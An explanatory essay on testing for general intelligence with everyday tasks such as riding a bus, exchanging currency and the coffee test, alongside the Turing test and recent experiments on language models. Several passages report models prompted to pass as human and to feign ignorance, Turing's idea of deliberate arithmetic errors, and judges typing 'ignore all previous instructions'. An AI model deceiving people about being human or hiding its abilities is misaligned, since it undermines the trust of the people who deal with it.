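# Everyday tasks as tests for artificial general intelligence

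## The proposal to list everyday tasks

One proposal for recognising artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to list tasks that ordinary adults can do without special training, and to call a machine generally intelligent when it can do the tasks on the list. For example, an ordinary adult in a foreign city can usually exchange currency and take a bus to the right part of town, even with a poor grasp of the language, and few people ever take lessons in either task.

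AGI in this sense is an AI system that can handle roughly the range of tasks a human can, including tasks it has not met before. The usual contrast is a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform across it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the level at a "well-educated adult". The inventor Ray Kurzweil's older definition requires success at any intellectual task a human can perform, which no single human could achieve.

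### Tasks, families and pass marks

"Take a bus" is too vague to test. A task here means a goal to reach from a stated starting point, in a stated environment, with a rule for judging success. One example is to start at the main railway station of a city you have never visited, with a phone and a little local cash, and reach a given address by public bus within ninety minutes, having paid the correct fare. The city, the script on the signs or the way of paying can change while the goal stays the same, and a set of tasks related in this way is a task family. When people say that adults can ride buses, they mean the whole family, whereas a machine that has practised only on the buses of Lisbon may have learned just one task in it.

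A competency is an ability that many tasks draw on. Taking the bus and using an exchange counter look quite different, but both require reading signs, doing a little arithmetic, planning a few steps ahead and working out what the stranger behind the window wants. Because of this overlap, a short list of tasks might stand in for a long one. At least among people, someone who can handle a few varied errands can probably handle others.

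A benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring and comparing different systems. For example, it might test every machine in the same twenty cities with the same time limit. A test battery is a set of tasks that a system takes together, with the results interpreted as a whole. A bus ride, a currency exchange and a visit to a pharmacy could make a small battery, and a machine that failed only at the pharmacy would have a different problem from one that failed all three tasks.

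The reference human is the person or group whose performance sets the pass mark, and the choice can decide whether a machine passes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on small coloured-grid puzzles, gave the second version of its puzzles to 400 people. The average person scored 66 percent, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, while the pooled answers of five to ten people contained every correct solution. A machine that scored 80 percent would beat the average person but not the pooled group. For the bus task, the reference human could be an experienced traveller or someone who has never travelled.

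### Why people want a list

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, asked for a "canonical" list of testable AGI definitions to use in arguments about when AGI will arrive. Some people at the time held that Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, was already a general intelligence. Others held that no machine would ever be one, even if it could do everything a human can. The contributor pointed out that two such people might expect the same events over the next few years and still give completely different answers about when AGI would arrive. The proposed list would contain definitions at several levels of generality, each with its own label and test, that everyone could refer to.

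The draft list had eighteen entries, some half-joking. A system only had to beat chance on a multiple-choice test from the internet that it had not been trained on to count as "Nano AGI". More demanding entries required a machine to drive a truck across the United States, write a book that reached the New York Times bestseller list, or win a court case whose outcome was not obvious beforehand. The last entry, "Impossible AGI", was for people who would never accept that any silicon machine qualified.

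The contributor then objected that most humans would fail nearly all of these tests, except those based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. If humans are the standard example of general intelligence, passing a test that most humans fail cannot be a requirement for it, though a machine's success on such a test might still be good evidence. The contributor therefore ended the post by calling for a "maximally inclusive test", one that most people would pass and clearly unintelligent things would fail.

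Everyday tasks are a natural answer to that call, although the post did not suggest them. A test of catching a bus, for example, would include most adults and exclude pocket calculators. But the replies to the post showed that inclusiveness is hard to define. One entry on the list required a machine to replace more than half of all human jobs, which the contributor thought no living person could do. One reader expected to manage more than half of them, given about three weeks of training and a command of every language, because so many people work as cashiers, administrators or assembly-line workers. Another replied that this might be true if one counts workers but false if one counts occupations. A third thought individuals were the wrong standard, because general intelligence could be a claim about humans in aggregate. The three readers were arguing about the reference human and how to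 count tasks, and anyone who lists everyday tasks will have to settle both.

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, gives a different motive for making a list. People were predicting that AI would soon do everything humans can do, but according to the essay, nobody in the field had bothered to work out what humans do. Benchmarks covered what was easy to measure. The essay's examples are more domestic, such as planning a child's summer, which means finding out what the child likes, checking which camps have places, and fitting the plan around the schedules of friends, relatives and other carers. A planner has to chase people for replies, decide when to assume and when to check, and keep track of hundreds of constraints without making a mistake.

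The essay opens with a remark by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. A mathematician who commented on the essay objected that any human who proved the hypothesis would have shown judgement, creativity and a grip on complexity, the abilities the essay found missing in AI. He or she allowed, however, that a machine might succeed by a more brute-force route, as chess programs did. It is therefore hard to tell from a proof alone how much of the ability carries over to other work, and testing the trip directly avoids that difficulty.

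A list of everyday tasks accepted beforehand by both those who claim AGI and those who doubt it would also make it easier to notice when either side changes its standard. Chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts, it suddenly mattered less. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes leading AI companies as now trying to collapse the boundary between human and machine that the field used to keep redrawing.

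### Four uses that pull apart

People want such a list for at least four purposes: to define AGI, to measure progress towards it, to settle forecasts about it and to give warning before it comes. The requirements for the items differ by purpose.

A list of tasks that defines AGI should be one that all general systems pass and all other systems fail. *A Definition of AGI* attempts this by dividing human cognition into distinct abilities and testing a machine on them. Kamradt has proposed that AGI exists when nobody can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. This amounts to an open-ended list, and a single such problem is enough to show that the definition has not been met.

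A list of tasks is more useful for measuring progress if the tasks range in difficulty, so that something changes from one year to the next. The exact position of the line hardly matters for this purpose. *road to agi*, one person's running checklist, has such a range. It has a tick beside training an untrained dog to sit, dated 2020, and empty boxes beside working the till at a gas station and performing five minutes of stand-up comedy that makes some of the audience laugh. Each tick is informative, but the ticks are hard to combine into a score because nobody knows how much each task should count. Researchers who drew up a roadmap to AGI thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure was practically impossible because human intelligence is so varied.

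Forecasters need tasks whose completion people will still be able to agree on years later. In March 2016, Grace (2016) asked readers of *Concrete AI tasks bleg* for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do, so that a survey could ask AI researchers to predict when AI would be able to do each one. Grace wanted tasks from across the subfields of AI, some nearly within reach and some very hard, and mentioned winning a five-game match against one of the best Go players as a task that would have suited the survey a little earlier. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* shows how carefully such tasks need to be worded. One item is to write concise, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, and it specifies what the system is given, including a statement of what counts as a sorted list. Two strangers could probably agree on whether a machine had done this, though few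 people would call it an everyday task.

A warning list should favour abilities that machines gain early, even narrow or unimpressive ones, because a task that a machine can do only after it can do everything else would give the warning too late. Some false alarms are acceptable in a warning list, but they would make a definition unusable.

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes a set of criteria once used for an AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The system must withstand questions that judges designed to reveal it as a machine, assemble a 1:8 scale model car from written instructions, score highly on a multiple-choice exam spanning many fields, and solve job-interview programming problems with 90 percent accuracy. These criteria are quite good for settling a bet, because people can look up the scores and see whether the model car is finished. They fail as a definition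 on the 2022 objection, since most adults cannot program and would not count as generally intelligent. They would also make a poor warning, because the system has to meet all four conditions. A machine that could do any office job but was too clumsy to build the car would leave the question unresolved.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Four years after the LessWrong post, people still disagree about whether AGI exists, often in the way the post described. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras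 Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Within days, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, declaring that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither executive named a test, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, none of which is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, answered Huang by pointing to one of these, a list of ten tasks. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed the list, with success on eight tasks as strong evidence of generality. On another test, ARC Prize's newest puzzles, Astra scored 99.9 percent when the setup preserved its reasoning between moves and 62.7 percent under the standard setup, but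 ARC Prize had cautioned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

Academics do not agree either. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. In Johnson's account for the University of California, they reject any single decisive test and consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, from adequate conversation to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving. They also deny that a mind needs a working body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. If they are right, a machine that cannot physically board a bus might still have general intelligence, and a list of everyday tasks would need to separate the thinking each task requires from the physical action.

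Vannacci (2026) replied in the same journal, in *AI and the human mind*, that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of cognitive behaviour that the mechanism alone could not fully explain. No list of tasks could meet this severe standard simply by recording successes.

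Other disputes are about what should count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Musser's article distinguishes generality, meaning how evenly a system's ability extends across different tasks, from how well it performs. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before the companies took it up, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. A list of everyday tasks could help test the claim of generality, but it would address Bach's objection only if the rules also limited how much a machine could read before attempting the tasks.

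## The Turing test and open questioning

A list of everyday tasks fixes in advance what a machine must do. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed leaving that choice to a human questioner, who could bring up any subject during the test. The Turing test is the main precedent for judging intelligence by performance. People have argued about it for decades and have recently run it with large numbers of volunteers, so there is some evidence of where such tests fail.

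### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version most researchers now use, a machine and a person of either sex both try to convince a judge that they are human.

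A machine therefore passes or fails by comparison with how well people play. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark given in many accounts, 30 percent of judges fooled after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. A machine could fulfil that prediction even if most judges identified it correctly.

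Turing used typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, and the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could therefore do well in the game by talking sensibly about bus journeys without ever taking one.

The paper's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines ("I never could write poetry"), and a chess problem, which the witness solves. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later argues that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

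### From passing to thinking

The argument that a machine that passes the imitation game can think has three premises: that questions can cover any subject, that the judge can follow up on the answers, and that answers indistinguishable from a person's are good evidence of thought. Failing the game proves little because, as Turing accepted, a machine might fail by thinking in a way very unlike a person.

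In support of the first premise, Turing wrote that question and answer could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". This is plausible for anything a person can show in words, such as knowledge, judgement or wit, but less so for abilities that people exercise mostly by doing. Someone can explain how to find the right platform in a crowded station and still get lost there. The premise also concerns what a judge could ask, and a judge with five minutes will ask about very little of that.

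Turing illustrates the second premise with an oral examination. The examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the witness objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student who has prepared only a few good answers soon runs out of them.

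The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) compares it to measuring length. To find out whether something is a metre long, you check whether its length is indistinguishable from that of an object you take to be a metre long. The same procedure should work for intelligence, with a person as the measuring stick. But a conversation is only a sign of whatever produced it, unlike length, which you can see directly when you lay two objects side by side.

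Turing defended his test by saying that we have no better evidence that other people think. We could be certain that another person thinks only by being that person, and instead of arguing about it we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This is a good reply to someone who would deny thought to any machine, whatever it did, but a weaker one to someone who has looked inside a particular machine and found nothing that could count as thinking.

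### A machine that looks up its answers

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers has written down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. The number is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds all the conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way for the hour.

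The machine would give a sensible answer to anything, including the follow-up questions about winter and Christmas. Yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. If he is right, no amount of sensible conversation can guarantee intelligence, and how a system arrives at its answers matters too.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block roughly estimates a hundred sentences in an hour and 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful choices for each, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that this does not matter because the claim that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly is about a concept, so a merely possible counterexample refutes it.

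Shieber gives up the claim about the concept and keeps the test. Shieber (2006) proposes that a pass should count as statistical proof of intelligence, which leaves room for a practically negligible chance of error. The question then is how long a memorising machine could last in the actual universe, and Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates the answer. Someone speaking at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information in each word, supplies roughly 16.7 bits a second. Each additional bit doubles the number of conversations that the machine must have in store, so a memory of *S* bits lasts for

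*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*S*) / 16.7 seconds.

Suppose the memory fills the whole universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres across. *S* is then about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup>, and the machine runs out of answers after 37 seconds, or around 120 words from the judge. Making the universe ten times wider adds about half a second. Signals also need time to travel to the memory and back, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. With a ball of memory a mile in radius that stores a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, the machine would last less than six seconds.

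A test of even a few minutes therefore rules out pure memorisation, but not every shallow method. Block suggests that a machine that only had to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, might manage with a smaller store of replies and some conversational tricks. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Ben-Yami disputes what the thought experiment shows, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner process, reveals that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, tests of behaviour could still work, but they may need to examine more than whether each reply makes sense.

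Block's objection is much more serious for a published list of tasks than for an open conversation. His lookup machine is impossible in practice only because the judge in an open conversation may say anything. A machine could memorise a list of fifty tasks with just fifty stored solutions, and storing that many is physically possible.

### Results since 1991

The Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, gave an annual award to the program its judges found most human, but no program ever won the larger prizes for a program they could not tell from a person. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick*, thirty judges held five-minute text conversations, and a third of them took the program for a human. That exceeded the figure in Turing's prediction,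 though most of the judges were not fooled. Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran a series of larger experiments on language models. They began with a simplified game in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 49.7 percent of games, against 66 percent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a narrower gap, with 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people.

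In 2025 Jones and Bergen restored Turing's second witness, so that the judge had to choose between a machine and a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the experiment, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes and then said which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

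Four systems played the machine. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were the main systems being tested. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turns key words into stock replies, were included for comparison. The language models received one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included some recent news and the instructions that the human players had seen. In the "persona" prompt, they also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. All the systems paused briefly before replying, with longer pauses for longer messages.

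The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A judge who guessed at random would do so half the time.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | not tested |
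| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual human. ELIZA's low score is evidence that the judges were not guessing or inattentive, since it would otherwise have scored about 50 percent. In the replication, 205 new participants had to keep talking for the full fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still could not reliably identify the person.

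Judges have done somewhat better in other set-ups. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, and 60 percent of the time when the partner was a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly distinguished human group discussions from model-written ones 61 percent of the time. All these figures are above chance, but none is high.

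Few people concluded that the matter was settled. According to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), some take the results as a sign of intelligence, some accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they passed at all.

### What the judges asked about

Jones and Bergen also sorted the games by what the judges did, which allows a check on Turing's first premise. Small talk about daily life or personal details came up in 61 percent of games, and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent. Although the judges could ask about any field of human endeavour, only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning of the kind Turing had in mind. Half of the five-minute games contained eight messages or fewer.

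Their reasons for deciding were similar. The most common was the witness's writing style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. According to Jones and Bergen, the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a human and departs from the judge's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can seem more human than real people, and it means the standard will shift as people's ideas about AI change.

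### Deception

One complaint about the test is that it rewards deceit. The human witness can win by being honest, but the machine has to lie and hide any ability that would give it away. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that for the models the test is "a game about lying". Judges who picked a witness as the human because it did not know something were right unusually often, so a model that knows a great deal has to feign ignorance. Turing called the objection that the game is unfair to machines "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine passes anyway.

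That answer defends the claim that passing the test shows a machine can think, but it does not make the test a good measure of general ability. A machine that could do everything an adult can, but faster, would have to hide its speed to pass. A list of tasks avoids this problem because a machine can complete a task such as exchanging currency without hiding how well it does arithmetic.

The persona prompt raises a related doubt. Without it, GPT-4.5 dropped from 73 percent to 36 percent, although the basic prompt stated the goal plainly. Jones and Bergen argue that the models' success still counts, because every AI system needs some instructions and because superficial tricks alone could not make a machine seem more human than half the people it competes with. This is a fair point about imitation, but the human witnesses were not coached on which character to play, and the researchers allow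 that coached witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5. Working out what a stranger expects of you is an everyday ability, and in this experiment the people who wrote the persona prompt did this for the machine.

*The flawed Turing test*, a LessWrong essay, adds that the test loses value once people build machines to pass it. In the essay's example, it would be astonishing if an AI designed to track rats across a city passed a Turing test, and the pass would be strong evidence of real intelligence. A pass by a system built for the test would be much weaker evidence. Success on a task list likewise becomes weaker evidence once developers start training on those tasks.

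### Short tests and untrained judges

Critics also complain that five minutes with a member of the public is too easy a test. Block warned in 1981 that judges might be gullible about machines that talk well and prejudiced against intelligent ones that talk strangely, and he found it silly to let the nature of thought depend on either.

The fifteen-minute replication partly addresses this complaint. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the short games and still did no better than chance against the two language models. With judges from Prolific, LLaMa's score fell from 65 percent in the short version to 56 percent in the long one. The extra time may have helped the judges, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Fifteen minutes is still short, and Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

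In the 2023 experiment, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, but the later experiments found no consistent effect of either. However, none of the later experiments recruited experts, told judges after each round whether they had been right, or paid them for correct answers. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried standard tricks, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, did best. It is unclear whether the tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them. An experiment with trained judges could test this.

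### Two repairs

The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a stricter version of the test that rules out short conversations and untrained judges. It is the subject of the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means the machine talks with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human competitors have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human competitors do their best to prove they are human.

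The pass rule is more lenient than these conditions suggest. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20 percent of the human competitors. With five competitors, this means half the judges only have to rate the machine above one of them. If the judges could not tell the witnesses apart and ranked all six at random, the machine would avoid last place five times out of six. It can therefore pass even if the judges can partly tell it apart, as long as no more than half of them rank it last. The two-hour length and the use of experts make the test difficult. Jones and Bergen's experiments had neither, so their results do not show that a machine has passed this test.

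Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" of work rather than imitation in his letter *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026). He bases it on what he thinks the public means by AGI, a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. The judge designs several days of work for the subject, which might begin with training for an unfamiliar job. The machine passes if it performs as well as a skilled human, according to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* (2026).

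Under this rule the machine can work faster than a person and admit to being a machine, because the judge assesses the quality of its work, not its typos. The judge does not reveal the tasks in advance, so the machine's developers cannot prepare a solution to each one. A reader discussing the proposal on DeepLearning.AI's forum, under the heading *The Batch*, doubted that any human-designed test can be novel enough to stop a machine from relying on familiar patterns. But human professionals rely on familiar patterns too, and if the machine handles whatever tasks the judge invents equally well, it is hard to say what more the test should require.

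Ng's reference human causes more difficulty because it is a skilled professional, and most adults would fail at the job a judge chose. A few days' training would help, but not enough to make a bus driver a competent accountant. The test would give good evidence about whether a machine could replace office workers, but that is a narrower question than the one about ordinary adults.

### Free judges and fixed lists

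A judge who chooses questions freely can test more than any fixed list can. The judge can follow up a weak answer, invent a task on the spot, and drop a subject once the machine has clearly mastered it. This freedom defeats the lookup machine, but only if the judge uses it, and the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly did not.

Open questioning makes scores hard to compare. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) lists difficulty of standardisation among the common criticisms of the test. For example, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt scored 45 percent with undergraduates and 65 percent with Prolific workers, in otherwise nearly identical experiments. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they shared a campus with the human witnesses, so they could check whether someone knew the local slang or the lunch spots. If two models had received these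 scores from different groups of judges, nobody could tell which model was better. A comparison system such as ELIZA helps by giving a rough measure of how strict each group was.

Using fixed material removes this variation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, is a benchmark in which AI judges read 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and try to identify the human witness in each pair. The judges' scores are comparable because they all read the same transcripts, but they can't ask their own questions.

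A test could publish its list of everyday tasks in advance and leave the details to a judge. For example, everyone would know beforehand that the machine had to cross a foreign city by bus and exchange some money. The judge would choose the city on the day, and could close the nearest bus stop halfway through the test.

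## What a bus ride and a currency exchange demand

The most carefully described everyday test for a machine is making coffee. In an interview published in 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A participant in an AGI workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 turned the remark into a test. In Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the participant calls it a *pons asinorum*, the traditional name for an early theorem in geometry that weak students could not get past. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) rates it more highly, as the equivalent of a Turing test for machines with bodies.

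### The coffee test

The robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or flat. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to whoever answers, and wait to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen and the coffee things, make coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and will have to ask how the householder takes coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

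These rules prevent some easy ways to succeed. Without them, a householder who worked for the robot's makers might own the one coffeemaker the robot could use, or might phrase every answer in words it could handle. The proposer also pointed out that it would be cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot than to program it to use everyone else's. The version that Adams and colleagues published adds one word to the proposer's text, requiring the robot to find "local" supplies and equipment, which seems to rule out a built-in coffeemaker.

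Adams and colleagues list some awkward cases too. The robot may have knocked on the wrong door, the householder may be out, or the person who answers may not want a robot in the house. Making coffee isn't the right response in any of these cases, so a judge can't just check whether the robot made coffee. Even in the right house, the equipment may be incomplete. A drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not, and the robot has to know this or work it out.

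The standard for comparison is a ten-year-old child. The proposer guessed that after a week of practice in a variety of homes, such a child could make coffee in the vast majority of others.

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. They argued that programming the movements for every coffeemaker in every kitchen would be too expensive, so the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn, and such a robot could learn similar chores too. But this argument depends on costs, which change. A company that expected to sell a million coffee-making robots might pay to train them in thousands of kitchens, and might end up with a robot that could make coffee anywhere but could not fold a towel. To detect this, a judge would also have to test the robot on a chore its makers had not prepared it for.

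### Writing the two errands down

Adams and colleagues warn that researchers who do not specify a task and its surroundings well may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with other work. The surroundings matter as much as the goal. Teams that had built self-driving cars to cross a desert had to rethink much of their approach when the next competition moved to city streets.

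The coffee test specifies exactly where the robot starts and what help it may have, but it sets no time limit, number of houses or pass rate. The table describes the coffee test under five headings, then uses invented details to describe the bus ride and the currency exchange under the same headings.

| | Coffee | Bus ride | Currency exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | At the door of an unfamiliar home | At the main station of an unfamiliar city, with an address, a phone and a little local cash | In the centre of an unfamiliar city, with 200 units of foreign currency in notes and a passport |
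| Permitted help | Answers to questions, but no physical help | Answers from staff and strangers, but no escort | Answers from clerks and strangers, but nobody else does the sums |
| Variation | Layout, equipment, the householder's taste, a wrong door | City, script, way of paying, a closed stop | Rates, fees, language, a refused banknote |
| Time limit | None given | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success | Coffee to the householder's taste, served in another room | Arrival at the address with the correct fare paid | Local cash in hand, correctly counted and within 1 percent of the best offer nearby |

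The rule about help needs the most care. Adults in a foreign city often ask for directions, so banning questions would make the test harder than the real errand. But if a stranger walks the machine to the right stop, the stranger has done the navigation for it.

The number of attempts matters as well. A machine that reaches the address four times out of five will probably pass a test of one ride. If it has to complete ten rides in ten cities without a failure, its chance of passing falls to about 11 percent.

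### Riding the bus

The traveller first has to plan the ride by finding the address on a map, choosing a route that passes near it and checking that the buses run at that hour. Finding the stop takes navigation and some spatial reasoning, because buses with the same number usually run in both directions and stop on opposite sides of the road. The side the traveller needs depends on whether the country drives on the left or the right.

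Paying the fare often means working out a local custom. Some drivers sell tickets, while others only accept tickets bought at a kiosk, which passengers have to stamp on board. Newcomers often learn the custom by watching the people in front of them, so this step draws on the ability to learn from others as well as on reading and arithmetic.

To board, the traveller has to recognise the right bus in the few seconds when its number is readable, and at some stops has to wave to make the driver stop. The traveller then has to keep track of the bus's position and get off at the right stop. This requires prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, possibly without a reminder. The final walk to the address requires navigation again.

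Wozniak's description of making coffee, which Charcoal Design quotes, includes "going down the wrong way, going back, finding the kitchen". He treated a wrong turn as an ordinary part of the task, and missing a stop is just as ordinary on a bus ride. The hard part is often noticing the mistake, because the only sign is a growing mismatch between the streets outside and the ones on the map. The traveller must then decide whether to walk back or catch a bus in the other direction, and check whether the ticket is still valid. A machine that follows a plan without checking it against what it sees will stay on the bus until the last stop. A judge could test for this by distracting the machine as its stop approaches.

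### Changing the money

The currency exchange involves less movement than the bus ride, but the other party benefits if the traveller makes a mistake. The traveller first has to estimate how much cash the trip will need and find a counter that looks trustworthy. The board at the counter usually has two columns, "we buy" and "we sell". To pick the right one, the traveller has to see the deal from the clerk's side, because the clerk is buying the money the traveller wants to exchange.

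The next step is arithmetic. Suppose, in an invented example, that a counter at the station offers 1.08 local units for each foreign unit and charges 3 percent commission, while a counter at the market offers 1.05 and charges no commission. For 200 foreign units, the traveller would receive:

Station: 200 × 1.08 × (1 − 0.03) = 209.52

Market: 200 × 1.05 = 210.00

The station has the better posted rate but pays less. Any commission above about 2.8 percent cancels its advantage, because 1 − 1.05/1.08 is roughly 0.028. If the station charged a flat fee of 5 local units instead, the better choice would depend on the amount exchanged. For 200 units, the station would pay 211 and the market 210, but for 100 units, the station would pay only 103 and the market 105. A machine that had only learned to avoid commission would choose wrongly for the larger exchange.

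The two counters' payouts differ by only 0.48 units in the original example, so choosing either satisfies the success rule in the table. A stricter rule would test the calculation, but it would also fail a sensible traveller who was already at the station and thought half a unit wasn't worth the walk. A judge who wants to test the arithmetic should make the wrong choice more expensive. If the station charged 8 percent commission, it would pay 198.72, and choosing it would clearly be an error.

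A refused banknote tests the ability to understand other people. The clerk may just push the note back and shake their head. The note could be torn, too old, too large to change, or a suspected forgery, and each reason calls for a different response. Another note will solve the problem if the first one was torn, but the traveller has to go elsewhere if the counter does not accept that currency. Someone who speaks little of the local language has to work out the reason from gestures or find a way to ask. Finally, the traveller should count the money before leaving, because it is hard to prove afterwards that any was missing.

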